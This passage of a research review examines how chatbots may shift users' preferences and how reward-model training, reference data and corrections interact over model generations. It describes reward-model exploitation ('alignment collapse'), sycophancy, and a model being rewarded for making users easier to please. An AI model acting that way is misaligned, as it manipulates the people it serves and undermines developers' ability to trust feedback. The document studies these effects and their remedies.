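| Some users with little exposure | Few such users, who also read AI-written text | Even people who never use a chatbot may have changed |

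### From a catalogue to open text

A film site shows the same film to thousands of people and can compare how people with different histories respond to it. A chatbot writes a new answer almost every time. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out what a company must assume to learn from such data. They treat the prompt x and the two answers y and y′ as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and the person's choice L as the outcome. Everyone has a potential choice L(x; y, y′) for every prompt and pair of answers, including those they never see. Recorded choices reveal the average potential choice under three conditions:

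- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the person would make when given that prompt and pair.
- Unconfoundedness: the prompts and answers people see are unrelated to their potential choices.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Then

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

Positivity can't be met for whole texts because there are too many possible texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features, such as topic, length and correctness, captures everything about a text that affects people's choices. The data then only need to include every combination of these features. This approach works fairly well for a taste for bullet points, since a company can easily label answers as bullet points or paragraphs.

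The difficulty is that features tend to occur together. Complete answers are rarely short, for example. To measure the effect, the researchers used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores answers on several qualities. They defined an answer's reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, hid both scores from the reward model, and varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data:

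| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is the realistic one. An ordinary test on similar data would hardly reveal the problem, because accuracy on such a test falls by less than two points from the top row to the bottom.

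Suppose an earlier chatbot used bullet points mainly in its most thorough answers. A reward model could then score bullet points highly even if users only valued the thoroughness. A correction that removed the reward for bullet points would also remove some of the reward for thoroughness.

### One answer instead of a slate

Chatbot logs often contain only an answer and the user's next message, with no slate of alternatives. *WildReward* (2026) turns that message into a rating. An enthusiastic follow-up question counts in the answer's favor. If the message is unclear, such as "Okay, next question", the instructions allow the labeler to judge the answer's quality instead, so some of the ratings reflect the labeler's opinion rather than the user's.

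Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted users' complaints and requests from two public collections of chats. Training on the content of this feedback improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

Pairs of answers are better because they provide a slate of two, but companies may discard the most informative pairs. Nie and colleagues removed pairs from Meta's training data if the answers differed too much in features such as length and number of emojis. This stops the reward model from relying on superficial style and probably keeps some induced shift out of the successor model, but it also removes the pairs that would best show whether users' taste for long answers or emojis had changed.

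### In place of a random recommender

A random recommender still shows people real films or articles, but a chatbot that chose its words at random would produce gibberish. Several other baselines could replace the random one.

A base model has only learned to predict text and has had no training on people's ratings. However, it tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it, so few people would use it for months. Its training text may also contain earlier models' writing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that language models helped write or edit at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

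An older chatbot is a more practical baseline, because the company already has it and people would willingly use it. But in the bullet-point example, it would reveal only two of the seven points of induced preference shift.

Human-written answers approximate a world without language models more closely. They would work for a test with a few thousand prompts, but people couldn't write them fast enough to replace a chatbot for months. People who write answers today may also use a model. Answers written before ChatGPT avoid this problem but don't cover new questions.

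Giving people no answer would match the no-chatbot baseline, but the company would receive no feedback from them in the meantime.

The best substitute is probably to randomize one feature and leave the rest of the chatbot unchanged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend this kind of targeted intervention over passively collected data. A company could randomly choose between bullet points and paragraphs for each suitable answer. This baseline reveals five of the seven points. It misses the two that come from using any chatbot at all, as well as the effects of features the company didn't randomize.

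### A few versions for nearly everyone

Carroll and colleagues (2022) hoped that real logs would come from many diverse recommenders. In contrast, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. When nearly all users move to a new version at once, a change in their tastes may come from the update or from anything else that happened at the time.

Tests before a full release provide some random variation. Meta typically gave the new version to a random 10% of users and compared them with another 10% for a week. A week may be enough to see whether people chat more, but not to see whether they slowly come to prefer a different style. For example, emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12 of Meta's model. If Meta had kept a random group on version 10 for six months, it could have tested whether seeing more emojis changed how much people liked them.

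### Users who choose their own questions

Even when everyone uses the same version of a model, people see different answers because they ask different questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon and like them. A reward model could learn that jargon suits these questions, even though other people asking the same questions would want plainer answers. Expertise affects both the answers people see (the treatment) and how much they like them (the outcome), so it violates unconfoundedness.

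Researchers tested a similar problem with a dataset in which some people had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the two groups had used different kinds of prompts. An augmented version of the dataset included artificial labels, so that every pair of answers had both kinds of judgment. The researchers could then vary how often a simulated user's prompts matched that user's objective, from 50% of the time (no confounding) to 100%.

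They compared three reward models. The basic one received the user's objective as an extra input. A "multihead" model summarized the text the same way for everyone, then scored it separately for each objective. An adversarial version added a network that predicted the objective from the summary, and training favored summaries that made this prediction difficult.

When prompts always matched objectives in the training data, all three models did well on new examples of the same kind, but accuracy fell to just under 55% when a user with one objective judged the other kind of prompt. Adding mismatched examples to the training data helped all three. The multihead model did much better than the basic one, and the adversarial version did better still, especially when confounding was strong. Better designs can therefore make good use of limited overlap between objectives and prompt types, but they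 can't make up for a complete lack of it.

The researchers also knew each simulated user's objective. A company would have to ask real users why they preferred an answer, or infer their objectives from other information, such as past conversations. Information used for a correction should date from before the user's exposure to the chatbot, because if the chatbot has changed what someone asks about, adjusting for their recent questions could hide some of its influence.

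### An exposure-conditioned reward model

A company could make exposure to earlier models an input to the reward model, then set that input to zero when training the successor. The following example is an illustration, not a published method or a real result.

Suppose 58% of people who use a chatbot for 10 hours a month prefer style B, compared with 74% of those who use it for 50 hours. Let e be monthly hours of use, and fit a straight line to the log-odds:

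P(B chosen over A | e) = σ(a + be)

The log-odds are ln(58/42) = 0.323 at 10 hours and ln(74/26) = 1.046 at 50 hours. The slope is b = (1.046 − 0.323)/40 = 0.0181 per hour, and the intercept is a = 0.142. At zero exposure, the model predicts that 53.5% of people prefer style B.

That predicts what people who don't use the chatbot would prefer, which may differ from what the heavy users would have preferred without it, since some people may use the chatbot more because they already liked its style. If only half the slope is causal, removing 50 hours of exposure lowers the heavy users' log-odds by 0.5 × 0.0181 × 50 = 0.452, to 0.594. Then 64% of them would have preferred style B, and setting exposure to zero would understate that share by about ten percentage points.

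| Share of the slope that is causal | 50-hour users who would have preferred B | Successor's use of B, if trained on that figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 89% |
| Half | 64% | 77% |
| All | 53.5% | 57% |

The last column assumes that the starting model uses both styles equally and that penalized training with β = 0.5 reaches its exact solution. All three rows fit the same data, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't show which is correct.

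The straight line is another assumption. If the log-odds rise with ln(1 + e), so that each extra hour matters less than the one before, the curve still passes through both observed points. But it predicts that only 31% of people prefer B at zero exposure, which would make the successor favor style A. Data from people with other levels of exposure would help choose between the curves, especially if some had hardly used a chatbot. Monthly hours are also a crude measure of exposure, since someone who uses the chatbot for 10 hours this month may have used it heavily for the past three years.

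The company would want predictions about many kinds of prompts. A model that took exposure as an input would resemble Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's basic model, with exposure in place of the user's objective. If heavy users mostly asked about programming and light users mostly asked for recipes, the model would have few examples of what people with little exposure want from programming answers, and the basic model did worst in that situation.

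### People who never use a chatbot

People with zero hours of use can still be influenced by language models, because they read and hear text that models wrote or affected. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites a synthetic-control analysis that attributes the spread of words such as "delve" in podcasts and academic talks to ChatGPT. This kind of analysis combines comparable series to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. The review also cites evidence that training on human feedback caused models to overuse these words, so raters' choices may already have affected the speech of people who have never rated an answer.

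*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) finds that unscripted spoken English has moved moderately and selectively toward the words that models favor, but notes that there is no counterfactual showing how speech would have changed without the models. Some of these words may already have been becoming more common, with language models speeding up the change. Better evidence would require following people for a long time and recording how much AI-generated language they encountered.

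This spread extends beyond speech and science. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) cites similar changes in English news, political speech and organizational writing, and extends the research to news in other languages.

The changes may still be small. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds changes in slightly over a thousand words in scientific papers, out of tens of millions of distinct words. This comparison understates the effect, because most distinct words in a large collection are very rare. The paper also finds practically no effect in mathematics and a strong one in computer science, so people's indirect exposure probably depends a lot on what they read.

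None of this research measures which answers non-users would prefer, but even a small spillover could distort a comparison between users and non-users. In the bullet-point example, the chatbot's true influence was seven points. If reading AI-written text had raised the share of otherwise similar non-users who choose bullet points from 53% to 54%, the comparison would give only six. If non-users had instead grown tired of AI-sounding text and only 50% chose bullet points, it would give ten.

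### How much training depends on users

The less a model's training relies on user feedback, the less any correction to that feedback can achieve. For the leading commercial models, the share of training that relies on user feedback is not public. EU law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic give no shares for user feedback, paid raters, AI feedback or tasks with checkable answers.

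OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company trained the model on users' interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, where earlier models had written the answers. It did not use interactions with GPT-6 Astra itself, as expected given that the summary is dated the day before the model's release. The company also used synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, along with data from vendors and experienced professionals. Synthetic data can pass on an earlier model's style even if no user has come to like that style.

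Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company may train on chats when users send feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise allow it. The company may also use data from employees' work with internal models, and these employees are probably among the most heavily exposed users.

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project tracks such summaries. It reports vague and incomplete information and lists 46 models for which it found no summary.

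Meta's character chatbots are better documented, and they learned mainly from trained annotators' choices. Nie and colleagues decided against using users' reactions directly in reinforcement learning. They used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help rank candidate answers for the model to imitate. On tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and some programming, developers can reward correctness without collecting anyone's preferences.

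In the bullet-point example, the correction has less effect when user feedback provides a smaller share of the reward. With β = 0.5 and a starting model that uses both styles equally, a perfect correction (from 60% to 53%) lowers the successor's use of bullet points from 69% to 56% if user feedback provides the entire reward. If user feedback provides only a tenth of the reward, and the rest does not depend on formatting, the same correction lowers the use of bullet points from 52% to 51%.

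Correcting ratings doesn't remove all user influence. In one experiment, Meta hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the average number in the chatbot's answers rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations used as prompts. Avoiding recent conversations would have a drawback, because training on prompts from the latest version's chats produced 10.6% more engagement depth (a measure of how much active users engage) than training on older ones.

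Companies also use feedback to decide which version of a model to release. If exposure to earlier models has changed what users like, this feedback will favor versions that match the changed taste, even when the training data don't favor that taste.

### Are paid raters exposed too?

Paid raters compare model answers all day, and many presumably use chatbots at home too. Some also use language models for the work itself. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) disabled right-clicking and the copy shortcut for its crowdworkers, because earlier research had found workers using ChatGPT for such tasks. It still rejected 49.2% of the submissions, for reasons including missing explanations and obvious copying and pasting, though it didn't attribute all the rejections to AI.

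Other projects seem to have let annotators use language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave AI judges the same guidelines as human annotators, except for the sentences about using language models, which suggests that the annotators could consult them. This matters for subjective judgments. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that AI suggestions anchored crowdworkers' labels on a deliberately ambiguous task, and left open whether experts would be less influenced.

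AI judges don't get tired as people do, but their judgments come from earlier models by design. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the cost of human comparisons at $2 to $5 each and of AI judgments at about a tenth of that, and reports that AI judges agree with people 85% to 90% of the time. High average agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias, since the people may have acquired the same tastes from similar models.

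Paid raters have an important advantage for research because a company can assign their prompts at random, which removes the confounding that arises when people judge answers to their own questions. The company can also record how many answers each rater has read, and randomly choose some raters to see more bullet points than others. At the guide's prices, 100,000 human comparisons would cost $200,000 to $500,000, which a large developer could easily afford. The results would show how exposure changes raters, though ordinary users might react differently.

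### The data each correction needs

Estimating counterfactual preferences requires a history of what each person saw and chose, preferably from their first use, and random variation in the chatbot's style that lasts for months. Normally, only the company running the chatbot can provide both. It could then estimate how exposure has changed users' taste for a few features, such as length, warmth or bullet points. It could not realistically estimate what they would have thought of every possible answer without that exposure.

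A full shift penalty needs even more data, because the company must predict how a new model's answers would change people over months of conversation. No public dataset appears to combine the long histories and randomized styles this requires.

A penalty on a particular behavior is much more practical. It requires only the model, a way to recognize the behavior and a target, so even a developer with no users could apply one. Shapira and colleagues' penalty on agreeing with users' false beliefs is an example. Meta similarly monitored features such as length, formatting and emojis throughout training to stop any of them from rising unexpectedly. But such controls treat natural and induced tastes alike, so they prevent some of the damage without estimating what users would have wanted.

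Exposure reweighting is the easiest of the three methods to add to existing training, provided the developer can link each label to the usage history of the person who gave it. Developers are well placed to collect these histories. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all the developers it examined trained on users' chats by default, though most let people opt out. People who opt out may have different tastes, and reweighting can't recover their missing feedback.

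Privacy measures can also remove the link between a label and its author. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, OpenAI said that when it developed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it separated conversations from user accounts before training on them. Before removing account details, a company could attach a rough exposure category to each label, such as under 10 hours, 10 to 50 hours, or over 50 hours. These categories would be enough for simple exposure weights, but not for capping each person's influence or tracking changes in their preferences.

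Even complete logs wouldn't show a company how much its users rely on rival chatbots. Someone who opens ChatGPT once a month may use Claude every day, but exposure reweighting based on ChatGPT logs would treat that person's feedback as almost uninfluenced by AI.

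## What happens over several model generations

A new model trained on corrected feedback will influence its own users, and their feedback will then train the next model. Companies don't release the data needed to follow this loop, so researchers have studied it mainly with equations and small simulations.

### Two coupled updates

Wei and colleagues model the case where users select some of a model's outputs and the next model imitates them. The company can mix those selections with reference data, meaning training data from outside the feedback loop. Let p_t(x) be the probability that generation t produces output x, p_ref(x) the share of x in the reference data, and η the share of the training data that users selected. The next model is

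p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η p_t(x) H_t(x)

H_t(x) is the factor by which users' choices multiply the frequency of x. If users pick style B in 60% of mixed pairs, and this raises its share from 50% to 55%, H is 1.1.

A vector φ(x) of length 1 describes each output's features, such as its tone or topic, and a vector w_t describes users' preferences. The score of an output is w_t·φ(x). For choices between pairs,

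H_t(x) = 2 E[ σ(τ w_t·(φ(x) − φ(x′))) ]

where x′ is a second output from the same model and τ sets how sharply users distinguish between scores. Preferences then move a fraction κ of the way toward φ̄, the average features of the new model's outputs:

w_{t+1} = (1 − κ) w_t + κ φ̄(p_{t+1})

Only the model changes preferences here, so every change is an induced preference shift, and users' counterfactual preferences are the ones they started with.

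### Lock-in without reference data

If users select all the training data (η = 1), the mix of outputs stops changing only when every output the model still produces has the same score. Wei and colleagues prove that any output can be such an end point, where the model produces only that output and users prefer exactly its features. An output takes over if it starts with a large enough lead both in the model and in users' preferences.

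One experiment used an image generator with ten image classes and simulated users who initially cared only about airplanes. Airplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. GPT-2, a small language model trained on news articles, wrote over 90% sports news within ten rounds when its simulated users preferred sports.

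The main experiments used a sharpness of τ = 5, which makes someone about 150 times as likely to pick an airplane as an image with none of an airplane's features. At τ = 1, the classes stayed fairly balanced for 20 rounds.

Lock-in can happen even if users' preferences stay fixed. If users pick style B in 60% of mixed pairs every generation, its share rises from 50% to 89% in ten generations. In the image experiment, faster-changing preferences delayed lock-in, because users who adapted quickly to the model while it was still balanced lost some of their initial preference for airplanes.

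### Designing the reference data

Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the system has one stable outcome and reaches it from any starting point. When 90% of the training data were balanced reference images (η = 0.1), the classes stayed close to equal for 20 rounds, whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats.

Reference data can be expensive, so the researchers also looked for the cheapest mixture that would keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the images. They assigned a cost of 1 to each airplane or automobile image, 11 to 16 to each bird, cat, deer or dog image, and 25 to 30 to each image from the four protected classes. Each round used 5,000 training images.

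| Reference data | User-selected share (η) | Cost per reference image | Cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 16.4 | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Balanced | 20% | 16.4 | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Designed | 67% | 26.81 | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The design covers the worst case, in which users never select a frog. Reference images make up 33% of the training data, so about 24% of them must be frogs to keep frogs at 8% overall. Each of the other three protected classes needs the same share, and automobiles fill the small remainder.

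The designed mixture costs a third less than the balanced mixture that met the target, but that balanced mixture exceeded the target comfortably. Interpolating between the two balanced rows suggests that a balanced mixture with η at about 33% would be just enough to keep ships at 8%, at a cost of about 54,600 per round. Compared with that mixture, the designed one would save about a fifth. The designed reference data also contain no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so nothing protects those classes.

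The method was less successful with text. To keep world news at 15% of GPT-2's output, the researchers had to aim for 40%, because the model produced much less of it than the equations predicted. Reference articles made up 90% of the training data, and about 44% of them were world news, yet world news reached only 14% of the output. With balanced reference data, it reached 12% with a smaller trade-off. A developer would therefore have to measure the successor's output, because the training mixture predicts it poorly.

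### How much reference data is enough

The theorem guarantees a single stable outcome if

η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^{2τ}(2 + e^{2τ}) and L_w = 2τe^{4τ}

For users who are nearly indifferent (τ close to 0), this requires η to be below 1/6. The limit falls to 0.28% at τ = 1 and to about one in ten billion at τ = 5, the value used in the experiments. A company would have to discard almost all of its user-selected data to satisfy it.

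The true limit must be much higher. Completely indifferent users pick at random, so their selections don't change the mix, and any amount of reference data will eventually pull the model to p_ref. The image experiment was stable at η = 10%, a billion times the guaranteed limit. Wei and colleagues describe the constants as worst-case and suggest larger values of η in practice.

In an idealized version of the image experiment, users' initial preferences begin to affect the long-run mix at around η = 43%. This version assumes that every image belongs entirely to one class, the reference data are balanced, and users pick from a very large pool. If users start out caring only about airplanes, solving the two update equations gives an even mix in the long run at η = 20%, but about 50% airplanes at η = 50%. Users with no initial favorite would keep the even mix at either value.

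The experiments ran too briefly to test what happens to preferences. With κ = 0.01, preferences can move at most 18% of the way to the model's average features in 20 rounds. The users who strongly preferred airplanes at the start therefore still did at the end, even though the images had stayed balanced. These runs show that reference data can stabilize a model when preferences are almost fixed, but they don't confirm the theorem's prediction that users with different initial tastes will come to agree.

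### What users come to like

At a stable outcome, preferences no longer change, so the second update equation requires

w = φ̄(p)

Users' preferences equal the model's average features. When there is only one stable outcome, users' starting preferences don't affect it, and the reference data largely determine what users come to like.

Suppose users would choose bullet points over paragraphs 53% of the time without a chatbot. Let half the training data be reference data, with τ = 1 and users choosing between pairs. If 80% of the reference answers use bullet points, the model ends up using them 84% of the time, and users choose them 67% of the time. If half the reference answers use them, users end up at 50%, and if 20% do, users end up at 33%. (The theorem doesn't guarantee a single outcome at this η, but solving the equations directly shows that there is one.)

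Reference data therefore don't restore counterfactual preferences. A company could keep users at 53% by using bullet points in 54.5% of the reference answers, but to choose that figure it would have to know what users would have preferred without the chatbot. If it updated its reference data with recent text, some of it written by earlier models, the anchor would move.

Real users probably keep some tastes of their own. If their preferences tend to return to a personal baseline, as in the hedonic adaptation model of Curmei and colleagues, reference data would influence those preferences less.

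### When the reward model drifts

Most developers train against a reward model, which they can refit between rounds on people's judgments of the latest answers. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how this process can go wrong even if human preferences never change.

The language model's answers affect what the next reward model learns. Let θ be the language model's parameters, ψ* the parameters of the reward model after refitting, and J the training objective. The full effect of a change in θ is

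dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂ψ)(dψ*/dθ)

The first term is the gain under the current reward model. The second, the steering term, is the gain or loss from changing the next reward model. Ordinary iterated training leaves out the steering term. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model overrates. New judgments may correct those ratings, but by then the language model is producing other overrated answers. Gauthier and colleagues call this decline into high-scoring, low-quality answers "alignment collapse".

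Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, puts an approximation of the steering term back. In its simplest form, it adds

−γ (r − U) ‖∇r‖²

to an answer's score, where r is the reward model's score, U is the answer's true value to people, ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly training on the answer would change its score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose γ‖∇r‖² is 0.5. An overrated answer with a score of 5 and a true value of 2 drops to 3.5, while an underrated one with a score of 3 and a true value of 4.5 rises to 3.75. The model now learns to write the better answer.

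Since U is unknown in practice, a second version estimates the error from the change in an answer's score between the last two reward models. If the score fell after refitting, the answer was probably overrated.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, over 500 rounds, with a frozen copy of the model standing in for human raters. Another model compared the final answers to 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Ignoring ties, the version that knew the simulated raters' preferences beat ordinary training 63% of the time. The version that estimated the errors, which is the only one a real company could use, won 55% of the time. The simulated raters preferred text to which the frozen model assigned high probability, but the final test rewarded truthfulness, so these results don't directly show that either version followed its raters better.

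In a small simulation, ordinary training also largely avoided collapse with either of two simpler measures, a bigger reward model or one that kept learning from all past data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that exploitation of the reward model decreased over four rounds, with most of the gains in the first three. Pooling the judgments from every round and restarting from the original language model each time worked best. Their simulated raters' preferences were also fixed. If preferences change, pooling keeps older, less influenced judgments in the data, but it dilutes natural shifts as much as shifts induced by the models.

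Foresighted policy optimization could make an induced preference shift worse. If the chatbot led users to like bullet points, the reward model's score for bullet points would rise from one round to the next. The practical version would then give bullet points a bonus, as if the old score had been too low. More generally, a model trained to anticipate its effect on future feedback could be rewarded for making users easier to please, as the long-horizon recommender was in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

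Even an accurate reward model can lead to extreme behavior if each generation is penalized for differing from the previous generation. With a style gap of 0.405 and a penalty strength of 0.5, the exact solution uses style B 69% of the time after one generation and 98% after five. If the penalty always refers to the original model, the figure stays at 69%. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that related training methods can collapse in this way under fixed preferences. These methods can also oscillate if preferences are cyclic, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Collecting more data from outside the current model and updating the penalty's reference model less aggressively can prevent both collapse and oscillation.

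### When poorly served users leave

A model can also change the data that later models are trained on by driving some users away. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) call this a self-consuming performative loop in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. In this loop, a model serves one group worse, that group uses it less, and the next model learns from fewer of the group's conversations. The researchers simulated this by reducing the disadvantaged group's share of the data by a fixed amount in each generation, and did not observe real users leaving.

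In one experiment, Llama3.1-8B learned to continue news articles while the share of left-leaning articles shrank over the generations. The original model gave 56% of its continuations a right-leaning slant. After three more generations, each made by training the previous model further on text it had written, the figure was 71%. It reached only 60% when human-written articles replaced the model's text and the left-leaning share shrank in the same way. The changing mix of articles thus accounts for about 4 points of the rise, and training on the model's own text for another 11 or 12. Retraining from the base model each time reduced the final figure to 65%.

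Keeping all earlier data slowed the growth of this bias but didn't reverse it. Wang and colleagues did better on the news task by generating several continuations for each article, scoring them for fluency and similarity to the real continuation, and sampling more from the disadvantaged group. On mathematics problems, the gap between easy and hard questions narrowed over the generations partly because the model got worse overall, so a narrower gap isn't always an improvement.

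Exposure reweighting works poorly when many members of a group have stopped giving feedback. Suppose a group that should have 60% of the influence now gives only 60 of 1,000 labels. Each of its labels needs a weight of 10, which reduces the effective number of labels to about 162. The members who stayed may also be the ones the model served best.

### Correcting once or at every generation

In one hypothetical example, when only one of two answers has bullet points, users pick it 60% of the time but would have picked it 53% of the time without the chatbot. The company trains each model to imitate the users' selections, starting from a model that uses bullet points half the time. A perfect correction replaces the 60% with 53%.

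| Correction | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | Eventually | Eventually, with half balanced reference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 89% | 100% | 55% |
| First generation only | 51.5% | 87% | 100% | 55% |
| Every generation | 51.5% | 65% | 100% | 51.5% |

Correcting once delays lock-in by less than one generation. Correcting in every generation slows lock-in a great deal but doesn't prevent it, because selection also amplifies the preference users would have had anyway. Preventing lock-in requires reference data or some other anchor. In this example, reference data reduce the damage more than the correction does, and the two work best together.

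The table holds users' actual choices at 60%, but in Wei and colleagues' model, preferences would keep moving toward the latest AI model's outputs even if the company corrected its training data perfectly. The gap between actual and counterfactual preferences could then grow with each generation, and so could the effect of any error in estimating it. Where reference data guarantee a single stable outcome, a one-time correction has no lasting effect, because the system returns to that outcome from any starting point. Without reference data, a one-time correction could have a permanent effect, but only if it came early enough to change which output becomes dominant. Measuring a new baseline from each generation's users wouldn't help, because earlier models would already have influenced them, just as recording Bob's preferences after his conversion preserves the conspiracy content.

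Repeated correction can do more for factual beliefs. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model a group of users who each gather evidence about an unknown quantity, tell a language model what they believe and then partly adopt its summary. The model mistakes these partly borrowed beliefs for new evidence, so the same evidence gets counted again and again. If λ₁ is the model's trust in each user, λ₂ is each user's trust in the model and there are n users, the group becomes confident in a false answer whenever

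nλ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, it is enough for both trust levels to exceed 0.1. If the model could learn only from what each user had found out independently, the double counting would stop and everyone would approach the truth. The correction would have to be repeated at every generation, because a single correction would leave the trust levels unchanged. Taste in answers has no such independent evidence to correct it.

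Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of this loop in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. The diversity of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after some GPT releases and stayed lower, which is consistent with the loop. In other cases diversity rose, perhaps because people had found more uses for the models. A new version can also attract different users or different tasks, so we can't tell from timing alone whether anyone's beliefs or preferences had changed.

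## Testing whether a correction worked

Nobody can observe counterfactual preferences, so a company can't check a correction by comparing its output with the right answer. The strongest check is to withhold the chatbot from a random group of users. Without that, the company has to rely on indirect tests, and a correction can pass several of these and still be wrong.

### Simulated users

Simulated users have known preferences, so researchers can check estimates against them. For the long-horizon recommenders that Carroll and colleagues tested in 2022, the true summed scores (engagement plus the two baseline scores) compare with the learned user model's estimates as follows:

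| Recommender | True score | Estimated score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the simulated users, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 | +2.58 |
| Trained on the simulated users, penalty | 16.05 | 14.87 | −1.18 |
| Trained on the learned model, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 | +3.81 |
| Trained on the learned model, penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 | −0.37 |

Among the recommenders trained on the simulated users, the penalized one has a true lead of 9.72 points but an estimated lead of only 5.96. The estimates preserve the ranking but are biased in favor of the unpenalized system.

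A company relying on these estimates would choose the right system but misjudge the trade-off. The penalty reduced true engagement by 2.21 points, but the learned model's estimate fell by only 0.16 (from 5.58 to 5.42).

Checking the engagement estimates wouldn't necessarily reveal such errors. For the unpenalized recommender trained on the learned model, estimated engagement under users' current preferences was 6.49, close to the true 6.40. But the estimated value of the same items under the preferences users would have had with random recommendations was 1.48, when the true value was −1.83.

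To test chatbots, researchers often have a language model play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people. The simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models weren't reliably more realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that simulated users are also too predictable and cooperative. If they approve of nearly everything from the start, a test can hardly show their approval rising with exposure.

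### Held-out choices

A company can also set aside some choices during training and test how well the reward model predicts them. This test can expose a bad choice model, but it can also make a good correction look like a mistake.

In the bullet-point example, a perfectly corrected reward model predicts that users choose bullet points 53% of the time, although they do so 60% of the time. Its average prediction loss on the users' actual choices is −0.6 ln 0.53 − 0.4 ln 0.47 = 0.683. An uncorrected model that predicts 60% has a loss of 0.673, so it scores better on this test.

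A more informative test would hold out the choices of people who had little exposure to earlier models, or who had seen a randomly assigned style. The corrected model should predict those choices better than the uncorrected one. The test is stronger with randomly assigned styles, because heavy users may have had different tastes from the start.

Consistency checks help identify answers that don't reflect a stable preference. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating questions in later sessions, rewording them and changing the order of the answers. In their analysis of two existing datasets, dropping the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Such checks can keep a company from mistaking random fluctuation for a preference shift, but a stable preference acquired from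 earlier models, such as a taste for bullet points, will still pass them.

### The retrained model

A reward model can look unbiased on a fixed set of answers and still produce a bad successor, because the successor writes different answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a penalty on answer length. As they strengthened the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so the damage would not have shown up on that test alone.

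Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or removes too much. This holds even if the test set includes the true value of every answer. The outcome depends on the language model that training starts from, and in their proof they construct four starting models for which the same correction has four different outcomes. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a method had removed a bias rather than moved it.

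They recommend using the corrected reward model with at least two different starting models, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. After correcting for bullet points, a company might also count headings, numbered lists and bold text. This would show whether the successor had replaced bullet points with other formatting, but not whether 53% was the right target.

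### Placebo tests

A placebo test applies a method to a case where the true effect should be zero. The deconvolution method produced its false alarms in such a test, on music listeners who had no recommender.

The company could test a chatbot's users on a topic the chatbot never covered. Suppose it compares heavy and light users, adjusts for their recorded differences, and attributes a seven-point gap in their preference for bullet points to exposure to the chatbot. It could then ask the same people to choose between pairs of photographs. If the same method also shows an effect of exposure on those choices, something other than the chatbot is probably affecting the results.

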